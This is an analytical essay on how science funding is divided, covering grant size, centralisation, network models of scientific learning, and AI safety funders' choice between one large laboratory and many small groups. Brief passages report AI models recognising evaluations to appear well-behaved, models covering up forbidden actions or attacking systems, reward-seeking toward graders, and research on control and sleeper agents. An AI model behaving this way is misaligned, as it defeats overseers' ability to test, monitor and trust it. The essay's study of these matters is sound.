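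Most of these studies count papers and citations. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure new ideas instead. They took 182,810 Japanese grants in the life sciences and medicine, and counted how often the recipients' papers carried index terms whose use was growing unusually fast. Recipients of larger grants produced more of these terms per person, but the smallest grants produced the most per yen.

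This result has a flaw that affects much of the research on grant size. Ohniwa and colleagues divided everything a scientist published in the six years after a grant began by the value of that grant, although the scientist would have published a good deal without it. Suppose two scientists would each produce 100 new terms without a grant. One gets 1 million yen and produces 101, and the other gets 10 million yen and produces 120. The large grant added two terms per million yen and the small grant added one, but dividing total output by grant value makes the small grant look far better, with 101 terms per million yen against 12.

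Japanese grants of this kind don't pay the lead scientist's salary, and the Canadian ones covered running costs such as supplies, fieldwork and students. A small grant can produce a lot of research when a university is already paying for the scientist and the building. A funder that has to cover salaries, rent and equipment can't expect as much research for the same money.

### Control over a field

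Much less evidence exists on what happens when a few people dominate a subject. The largest study, *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, is about the reliability of results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular human gene, then checked the direction of each effect against a large set of experiments run by robots.

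They also measured centralisation for 2,493 claims supported by at least two papers. Their score is zero if every author worked on the same number of papers about the claim, and it rises if a few authors worked on most of them. The odds of replication for the most centralised claims were 0.36 times the odds for the least centralised. Among claims that many papers supported, the predicted probability of replication was about 45% higher when the community was decentralised. Such a claim from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim that had appeared in only one paper.

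Authors seldom contradict their own earlier work, which may be part of the reason. Pairs of papers agreed 98.9% of the time when they shared an author and 88.9% when they didn't. It's also possible that other groups tried to confirm the weaker claims, failed, and never published, leaving only the original authors with papers on the subject.

Centralisation in this study depends on how independent the teams are, not on who employs them, so two independent teams in the same institute count as decentralised, while a professor who publishes the same claim from three universities in turn does not. A large laboratory could therefore do well by this standard if its teams checked each other's results with different people and methods. Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of decentralisation, which is that people who have worked together before are more productive.

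In *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, Duede and Evans (2024) cite research by Pierre Azoulay and two co-authors on eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After each death, the scientist's collaborators tended to contribute less to the field, while outsiders contributed more, often using different approaches and attracting many citations. This is some of the best evidence that a scientist's dominance keeps newcomers out, since the timing of a death is unlikely to depend on whether the field has run out of ideas. Duede and Evans say that new work emerged only where the dead scientist's former students didn't control the leading journals and grant panels.

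One proposal is a competition policy for science, under which funders would make sure that important findings get independent tests and important problems get more than one approach. James Evans co-wrote this proposal, the replication study and the 2019 study of team size, so the three are not independent of one another, although the research on deaths is by other people.

Concentrated research funding also tends to stay with the same recipients. *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* (2025) found that in Germany's Excellence Initiative, a national programme to support elite research, subject fields with more professors and more existing grants were more likely to win, and first-phase winners were extremely likely to win again.

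*Improving disruptive research in the EU* (2026) argues that a few highly competitive institutions are unlikely to deliver the results the EU wants. As evidence, it compares whole research systems by their very highly cited papers. In graphene research, Singapore and the EU's main programme for elite scientists published similar numbers of papers, but Singapore had 17 papers with 126 to 315 citations and the EU programme had 5. This gap shows that systems of similar size can perform very differently, but it is weak evidence of how many institutions a system should have.

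### Dividing researchers among approaches

Philosophers of science have studied the more basic problem of how a community should divide its effort when nobody knows which approach will work. Philip Kitcher published an influential analysis in 1990, and a made-up example illustrates the idea. Ten researchers can choose between two approaches. If all ten work on the more promising one, it has a 60% chance of success. With seven people it still has a 55% chance, and the other three could give the second approach a 24% chance. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, dividing the group this way raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 1 − (0.45 × 0.76), or 66%, even though three people are working on the approach that everyone considers worse.

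Researchers who each want to work on the approach most likely to succeed won't divide themselves in this way, but ambitious ones might. If all ten work on the favourite, each has a 6% chance of getting the credit, while someone who works alone on the rival might have a 10% chance. According to the lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher concluded that scientists who seek fame may make science more successful than those who seek only truth. Michael Strevens made a related case for the custom of giving all the credit to whoever discovers something first.

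Kitcher's reasoning supports pursuing several approaches, but a single organisation could pursue them all. The director of one laboratory could assign seven people to one approach and three to the other. But the director would have to keep paying for work that will probably fail, and nobody outside the laboratory could correct the director's decision.

Kevin Zollman added communication to the problem. In his model, doctors compare an old drug that works exactly half the time with a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug currently seems better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. They learn about the new drug only while somebody is prescribing it. If the new drug is better but an unlucky run of results leads everyone to stop prescribing it, the community never finds out.

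Unlucky results spread fastest when everyone sees everyone else's. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, someone will probably keep using the new drug long enough to get better results. Zollman (2007) found that communities with fewer links were more reliable but slower. Zollman (2010) concluded that science needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to protect good ideas and then ends. Either poor communication or stubborn researchers can provide it, but in a community with both, the disagreement never ends.

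Philosophers often use peptic ulcers as the historical example. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, and took decades to return to it and find it largely right.

Later work has shown that the benefit of sparse communication shrinks when the new drug is more effective or the community is larger. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran Zollman's model with different numbers. In his original model, the new drug worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. With six researchers, the ring's advantage fell to about 2% when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 53%. With 100 researchers and the original drug, the fully connected community found the right answer 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

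Rosenstock and colleagues call cutting communication a "robustly poor recommendation", because collecting more data or adding researchers gives the same benefit without the delay. They accept that some temporary disagreement is necessary, because this result holds across many models. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about diversity with a different model. In that model, fast communication leads everyone to the currently best option and leaves them slow to adapt when conditions change. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which simulated learning on a network of real people's recorded contacts, also found that results depend heavily on the parameter values chosen.

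What people communicate can matter more than how much. Hallgren and colleagues simulated researchers choosing between two theories of combustion, one based on oxygen and the other on phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Half of the researchers saw evidence that fitted both theories, and half saw evidence that favoured oxygen. When the two halves shared only their predictions under each theory, the first half came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both halves settled on oxygen, the correct theory.

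Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the same mechanisms that sustain disagreement can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. The models support funding some people to continue with an unpopular approach, but they give little reason to keep those people from seeing everyone else's results.

### Twenty groups or one laboratory

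The chance that at least one of several projects succeeds depends heavily on whether they can fail independently. Suppose a funder supports twenty groups, each with a 5% chance of solving a problem. If the groups succeed or fail independently, the probability that all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%.

Suppose instead that all twenty groups follow the same approach, so that either all succeed or all fail. The chance of any success is then only 5%. The expected number of successful groups is one in both cases, but in the second case the funder usually gets none and occasionally gets twenty, nineteen of which add little.

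Real projects fall somewhere in between. When all twenty rely on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if the assumption holds, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or 44%.

Small grants lose this advantage if they are too small to be useful. Suppose the funder has $20 million and each approach needs at least $4 million to have any chance, with $3 million going to equipment and $1 million to people. If one laboratory can buy the equipment once and use it for every project, it has $17 million left for people.

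| How the funder spends $20 million | Approaches under way | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty separate groups with $1 million each | 0 | 0% |
| Five separate groups with $4 million each | 5 | 23% |
| One laboratory, all on the same approach | 1 | 5% |
| One laboratory, seventeen independent approaches | 17 | 58% |
| Shared equipment for seventeen independent groups | 17 | 58% |

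With the minimum budget, twenty small groups go from the best choice to the worst, behind even a laboratory that commits entirely to one approach. A laboratory that keeps its projects independent does better than either, but so would a shared facility open to outside groups.

The table assumes that money beyond the minimum doesn't improve an approach's chances, which is unfair to the laboratory with one approach. To match the five separate groups, spending five times as much on that approach would have to raise its chance from 5% to 23%. Fortin and Currie's steepest estimate for highly cited papers, 0.43, implies that it would only double the chance, to 10%. The scientists they studied had small grants and didn't need expensive machines, so this is only a rough guide.

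Fields differ in whether they have a minimum budget and in how much of it groups can share. Fortin and Currie found hints of a threshold at $16,000 to $25,000 a year, below which extra money made no difference, but their sample had too few scientists to confirm it. The minimum for a particle accelerator is in the billions of dollars.

Teams inside one laboratory are also harder to keep independent than the table implies. Seventeen teams with the same director, equipment and hiring policy are likely to share some assumptions. Seventeen outside groups might too, as the Danish funding data suggest, but a single director can close seventeen teams only if they are all in the same laboratory.

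### Funding like a venture capitalist

James Evans told UChicago News that funders should behave like venture capitalists instead of big banks and support "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts". He said that most would fail and that the aim was to improve the odds of a major success.

The portfolio calculation supports this advice when projects are cheap and fail for different reasons. Evans makes an exception for questions that only one massive collaboration can answer, such as those behind the Large Hadron Collider, which covers the extreme case of projects that need a minimum budget. Many projects cost less than that but more than a small grant would cover, and the advice gives no guidance on how small is too small for them.

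"Disconnected" groups could be groups that use different methods and assumptions, or groups that don't hear about each other's findings. Using different methods and assumptions makes groups less likely to fail together, and the replication study gives another reason to want different people checking a result. Rosenstock's results suggest that keeping groups from hearing about each other's findings mostly wastes time.

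The 2019 study that Evans was describing also supports his advice less directly than it seems to. It counted authors, and no version of it compared funders who made many small grants with funders who made a few large ones. Huang and Xie dispute its result, and the corrected effect of each added author is tiny. Studies of grant size are closer to the question, and they give his advice moderate support, mainly in fields where salaries come from another source.

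Venture capitalists make small bets, watch how the companies develop, and put much more money into the ones that do well. Research can work similarly. Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested to The Conversation that an unconventional idea starts with a few people and attracts a larger team if it survives early scrutiny. Duede and Evans describe a comparable method at DARPA, the US defence research agency, which brings together diverse approaches to a problem and then drops all but the most successful.

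Staged funding reduces the problem of the minimum budget, because a funder can test many ideas cheaply before paying for expensive work on a few. But the funder has to recognise the best ideas early. Small teams' papers tend to gain recognition slowly, so early cuts would probably end some of the work that small teams are supposed to be good at.

Duede and Evans's history of AI illustrates the danger. Programs that followed explicit logical rules had early successes and for decades drew interest and funding away from neural networks, which later overtook them. More money might not have helped neural networks much at first, because computers were too weak for them to do well. But a funder who kept only the early winners would have cut neural networks entirely. Keeping a few researchers on a losing approach costs little compared with restarting it after everyone who understood it has left.

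## One large AI safety laboratory or many small groups

Funders of AI safety research now face this choice with very large sums. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2026 it approved $160 million, almost as much as its total for 2024, for Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to have 40 to 80 staff working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

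Nobody in the debate seems to want all the funding to go to one organisation. Resolution expects many other organisations to grow alongside it, and Coefficient Giving also pays people to start new ones. They and their critics disagree about how concentrated the funding should be.

### How funders divide the money

*AI safety funder bulletin* compiles figures, many of them estimates, for the main philanthropic funders. The average grant in the table is the 2025 total divided by the number of grants.

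| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1.8M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | Not listed | – | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $390,000 | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $370,000 | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $26,000 | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | – | $250M |

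The bulletin's 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own total, probably because the bulletin also counts grants from a second fund. Using either total, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the 2025 money in the bulletin's full list. If the 2026 estimates are right, its share will fall to about 56%. Both percentages are rough because some money passes through two funders and appears twice.

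The Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs, spreads its money much more widely. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced a first group of 60 grantees. Grants go up to £1 million, and occasionally higher. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. If the first 60 grantees received all of it, the average grant would be £450,000.

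Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget and about 90 times Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025. Some people have now worked under both models. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI, and his colleagues at Resolution include researchers from the team that ran the Alignment Project.

Several medium-sized organisations fall between these extremes. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a laboratory that raised its money from several funders in 2025.

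### The argument for many small groups

People who use the research on disruptiveness to argue for many small groups rely on five claims:

1. Small teams cause more disruptive work.
2. AI safety now needs disruptive work more than developmental work.
3. One large laboratory means large teams.
4. Separate groups would try different approaches.
5. The gain from dividing the money exceeds what the field loses in scale.

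Even without the claims about team size, one can argue that many groups would be better because they would try different approaches. This argument doesn't depend on the disruption index. Either argument holds only if the gain from having many groups outweighs the loss of scale.

### Disruptiveness in AI safety

Nobody appears to have measured how team size relates to disruptiveness within AI safety, so the claim that small teams make work more disruptive rests on studies of science in general. In those studies, the corrected effect of each added author is tiny, and researchers still dispute whether it is positive or negative. The 2019 study also offers little direct evidence about computer science.

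A study of AI safety using the disruption index (D) would face worse problems. Much of the field's work appears as forum posts, web essays and company reports, which citation databases often miss. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind, at least three of which are forum posts from its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes a series of informal updates, *Circuits Updates*, partly for results that it is unlikely ever to write up as papers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) used one to announce an improved method for reading concepts out of a model's intermediate layers.

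Missing posts would distort D as well as shrink the sample. Suppose a safety paper builds on a forum post, and 20 later papers cite the safety paper, 15 of them together with the post. Assume that nobody cites the post on its own or cites any of the paper's other references. N_F is then 5, N_B is 15 and D is −0.50, so the paper is clearly developmental. If the database leaves out the post, all 20 papers count toward N_F and D becomes 1. If small groups publish more of their work as posts than large laboratories do, errors like this would also vary with team size.

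Even with perfect records, the scores would come late. A paper from 2026 won't have five years of citations until 2031, while Coefficient Giving and Resolution think that AI powerful enough to transform the world could arrive within the next few years.

### New ideas or better tools

Safety research includes several kinds of work. Some researchers describe new problems or propose new methods, while others build evaluation suites, develop interpretability tools or train large models. A few well-known papers from before 2025, which are now part of the field's history, illustrate the differences:

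- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out practical ways in which learning systems could cause accidents.
- *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- *AI Control* (2023) asked how to use a model safely even if it is trying to undermine its developers.
- *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) used language models to produce tests for language models.
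- *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) broke a small language model's activity into components that people could interpret.
- *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a model to correct its own answers against written principles.

| Paper | Kind of work | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Problem statement | 6 |
| *AI safety via debate* | New method | 3 |
| *AI Control* | New method | 4 |
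| *Model-Written Evaluations* | Evaluation suite | 63 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* | Interpretability tool | 25 |
| *Constitutional AI* | Training at scale | 51 |

The cases in the table were hand-picked, so they are only weak evidence that small teams have the ideas and large teams build things, as they seem to show. Counterexamples include *TruthfulQA* (2021), a widely used set of test questions that had three authors, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which made a new problem concrete by training models with hidden bad behaviour and had 39. Researchers at Anthropic led all three of the large teams in the table, so the pattern may partly reflect how one company credits its staff.

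Recent work fits less well with the pattern of large teams refining existing ideas. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present an improved interpretability tool in one of Anthropic's updates. In another, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026, *Circuits Updates*) present a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into separate features. Both projects refine existing tools, but they needed only two or three people.

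Deciding which kind of work the field needs more is harder. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a case in which a simple, familiar technique mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's evaluations, but only because it had recognised the tests. Researchers took the model's internal activity on a prompt about a test, subtracted its activity on a prompt about a real user, and used the difference to make the model stop treating evaluations as tests. They could then resume measuring its behaviour. Nanda says that years of ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks contributed essentially nothing to this.

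Resolution, by contrast, regards most safety methods at AI companies as reactive, because they work but offer no principled reason to expect that they will keep working. It wants to pursue theoretical ideas that might provide one, and it thinks new ideas will become more valuable if AI systems can automate the rest of the research.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* may be an example of disruptive work by one person. Many interpretability researchers believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so they train sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this belief rests on misread evidence, including a famous example that he helped to find. When he retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from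 almost none to 99–100%. He also estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job when he counts positive and negative activity separately.

If he is right, later researchers could study neurons directly and would have less reason to use or cite the tools built to untangle them. But he calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some of his figures come from preliminary audits. The essay shows that one person can challenge a field's assumptions, not that small teams do so more often than large ones.

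The time available also affects what kind of work is worth funding. In science generally, disruptive papers tend to gain recognition slowly, and an idea accepted in 2040 may come too late for AI safety. Safety researchers seem to respond to each other faster. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a paper on whether models learn to please whoever grades them, and by early December an outsider had tried to replicate it. So the field can probably use new ideas quickly, but nothing here shows that it needs them more than it needs better tests and monitoring.

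### Small teams inside large laboratories

A large laboratory can work in small teams, in AI safety as elsewhere. Anthropic is a very large company, yet it published the two-author and three-author projects above. Its *Research* page lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and testing for dangerous capabilities, among other subjects.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, is an example of the reverse case, in which one team spans several employers. It presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model is rewarded for successful attempts. Four of its seven authors work at Apollo, and the other three work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood. The paper states that the broader research agenda is Apollo's alone, so the four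 organisations could work on it together without sharing a strategy.

A funder worried about large teams could therefore ask a large laboratory to keep its teams small. Resolution plans something like this, with a few research directors who will have substantial freedom to choose their team's research, culture and staff.

### Whether separate groups would differ

Large laboratories can still reduce variety, because one decision can redirect many people. Also on 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described such a change at Anthropic. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

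Lindsey gives good reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss bad intentions. Anthropic also needed researchers to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. But one team made the change, and it affected everyone on that team. If twenty groups had been pursuing the original goal, each would have decided for itself, and some would probably have continued.

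The history of the field only partly supports that guess. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues there published in December 2025, also called on researchers in industry and academia to follow. The companies compete, yet their interpretability teams moved in the same direction.

The groups may have converged because they saw the same evidence. Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It found them useful for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. If separate groups converge because an approach has disappointed them, that is partly a sign of good judgement, but there is a risk that nobody will keep working on the approach in case the judgement was wrong.

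That hasn't happened in interpretability. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 people across many organisations were working full-time on the ambitious approach. Cammarata's essay appeared about two months before Anthropic's announcement and argued for more optimism about understanding whole networks. Cammarata was well placed to write it as an employee of a company with a different strategy.

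Several groups have studied reinforcement learning but approached it differently. Before the Apollo paper, a 2026 forum post, *Physics of RL*, used a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to seek reward for its own sake. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from another group, Geodesic, also uses a toy model of reinforcement learning. Geodesic focuses on the state of a model before reinforcement learning begins, while Apollo focuses on the pressures during it.

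Shared funding also limits how independent small groups can be, and one funder supplies more than half of this field's money. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that the field's main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), he asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. After such a crash, small groups with different research plans could all lose their funding at the same time.

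### What small groups cannot afford

Small groups might produce more varied research but still do less good if they lack the computing power or models they need. What they need depends heavily on the project. Theoretical work can require little more than salaries, and many experiments use models that anyone can download. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's training service for safety research on such models.

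The outside attempt to replicate the July paper shows how much one person can do. The original researchers took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning, used synthetic documents to teach each one what its grader wanted and what some other authority wanted, and checked whether later versions sided more with the grader. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear.

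A single researcher produced a useful result and published all the code. But the original study used one of OpenAI's models. The effect may be absent in Olmo because Olmo was trained differently, or because the original finding was less general than it seemed. Researchers can't tell which without access to the intermediate versions of OpenAI's model.

Resolution expects this problem to get worse. It argues that developers will keep their most advanced models private for longer, and that they may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack strong security, or may need someone else's permission to do so. A secure computing system costs a lot to build and run, and an organisation with many projects can spread that cost across them, while a group of four can't.

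AI agents could lower the number of people that a useful group needs. Resolution says that coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and vigji's project suggests how much one person can now attempt. But agents don't necessarily lower the amount of money a group needs. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it will spend on computing to run language models that help with reasoning and to run small and medium experiments. It has ruled out large training runs. The unconditional part of its grant, $108 million, is still at least $1.35 million for each planned employee, about as much as the Alignment Project's usual maximum for an entire project. Yearly spending is unclear because the announcement doesn't give the length of the grant, but the amount per employee suggests that a laboratory with few people can still be expensive.

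Dividing money among many groups also takes work. At its average grant size in 2025, Coefficient Giving would need about 565 grants to give away $1 billion, compared with the 226 it made that year. It says staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and vet the projects. A shortage of grantmakers favours large grants even if large laboratories do no better research.

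*Regranting in 2026* (2026) proposes giving many part-time grantmakers their own budgets. It argues that each grantmaker knows only certain people and subjects, so a newcomer's first $100,000 of grants will often be better than a professional's last $100,000. Manifund works this way, and in 2025, with one full-time employee, it made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving did with about 70. Manifund's grants were far smaller and presumably needed less checking, so the comparison exaggerates the saving in staff. Even so, the cost of making small grants depends on how a funder organises itself, so it isn't always a reason to avoid them.

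Dividing the money among small groups therefore looks likely to do more good than harm for theory, criticism, replication on open models and early tests of new ideas. A net benefit looks less likely for work that requires the newest private models. Nobody has measured the gains or losses for either kind of work.

### The case for one large laboratory

Resolution makes the most detailed case for putting a large share of the money into one organisation. Its argument also has five parts:

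1. Ideas from different research areas combine, and researchers combine them faster under one roof.
2. Large organisations can pay for the security that access to advanced models requires.
3. Automated research needs more engineering and computing than small nonprofits can manage.
4. One large organisation can raise money more easily than many small ones.
5. A large organisation can still pursue many approaches.

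The argument about combining ideas starts from the experience of the two teams that formed Resolution, each of which needs something from the other. Researchers at Timaeus, a nonprofit, study how networks change during training, which may show when to intervene. The team from UK AISI studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, which may show what the intervention should aim for. If separate organisations exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only about six exchanges before then.

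That is a reasonable argument for frequent contact, supported by the finding that scientists in the same city more often conceive research together. It is a weaker argument for a single employer, because the two teams discovered that their work fitted together while they were at separate organisations, and seven people from four organisations wrote the reinforcement learning paper. Resolution itself will have staff in London and Melbourne as well as at its main office in Berkeley.

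Security is a better reason for size, because a partly built security system is of little use. Yet Resolution says only that developers *may* refuse access to a laboratory without good security. Partnership is another way to get access, since OpenAI has already let Apollo study unreleased versions of a model. A partner depends on the developer's goodwill, however, and Resolution wants to stay independent partly so that it can speak out if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies hope. A larger organisation wouldn't obviously escape this dependence, since it too would need the developer's permission.

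The claim about automation is the most speculative. Resolution openly doubts whether automated alignment research will work in time. Language models make mistakes, which are hard to catch when a project relies on a researcher's sense of what is promising. Resolution hopes to filter out false progress by checking theory against experiments, and says that one team could warn the others about obstacles it finds. A big computing budget could speed up many projects at once if the method works, or produce a large amount of unreliable research if it doesn't.

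Resolution has shown that a large organisation can raise money. It went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Whether this helps the field depends on how the money would otherwise have been spent. Coefficient Giving says it still turns down many good proposals, but it also lacks the staff to investigate more of them, so without the large grant it might have spent the money more slowly instead of making ninety smaller grants. Smaller grants can also be quick. Coefficient Giving took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

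The portfolio calculation for twenty groups and one laboratory supports the claim that a large organisation can pursue many approaches, provided that its projects really are independent. Resolution's research directors will have considerable freedom, but they all report to Irving. Resolution also criticises the AI companies for letting urgent work narrow their safety research to too few approaches, and concedes that the same could happen to its own staff. It hopes to prevent this by making variety part of its culture from the beginning, but the organisation is too new for anyone to know whether it will succeed.

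Resolution also acknowledges that it will be trying to hire from the small pool of experienced researchers who could lead new organisations. It doesn't plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring, so it may leave fewer opportunities for younger researchers with ideas of their own. If Baten is right that teams with more first-time authors produce more disruptive work, losing those opportunities could matter as much as the size of the laboratory.

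### Mixed designs

Several funders combine central resources with independent research. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing, in any combination, at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The institute created the hubs because it worries that AI is concentrating computing power, talent and decisions in too few hands. Projects keep their own leaders but share a building, which gives them some of the contact that Resolution wants from a single organisation.

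The Alignment Project leaves its grantees in their own institutions and helps pay for computing as well as people. UK AISI's staff also worked with shortlisted applicants to improve their plans, which probably made the proposals better but may have made them more alike. OpenAI contributed to the project even though it has large safety teams of its own. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

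Coefficient Giving supports both models. It funds Resolution, and through *Project Tailwind* it is looking for founders of new safety organisations, especially among people now working at AI companies. The plan would give the field more independent leaders, although most of them would start with the same funder. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding outside researchers, and Resolution has promised to speak up for smaller groups when it talks to funders.

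None of these designs yet gives small independent groups secure access to the most advanced private models, which is what they find hardest to get. A shared facility could in principle provide it. One organisation would run the secure computers, and each group would choose its own experiments. The models' developers would have to agree, and the facility would need rules for admitting groups so that its operator didn't become another central decision-maker. Resolution hopes to share its automation tools with other safety organisations, but says it is unclear how that would fit with the security that access to frontier models requires.
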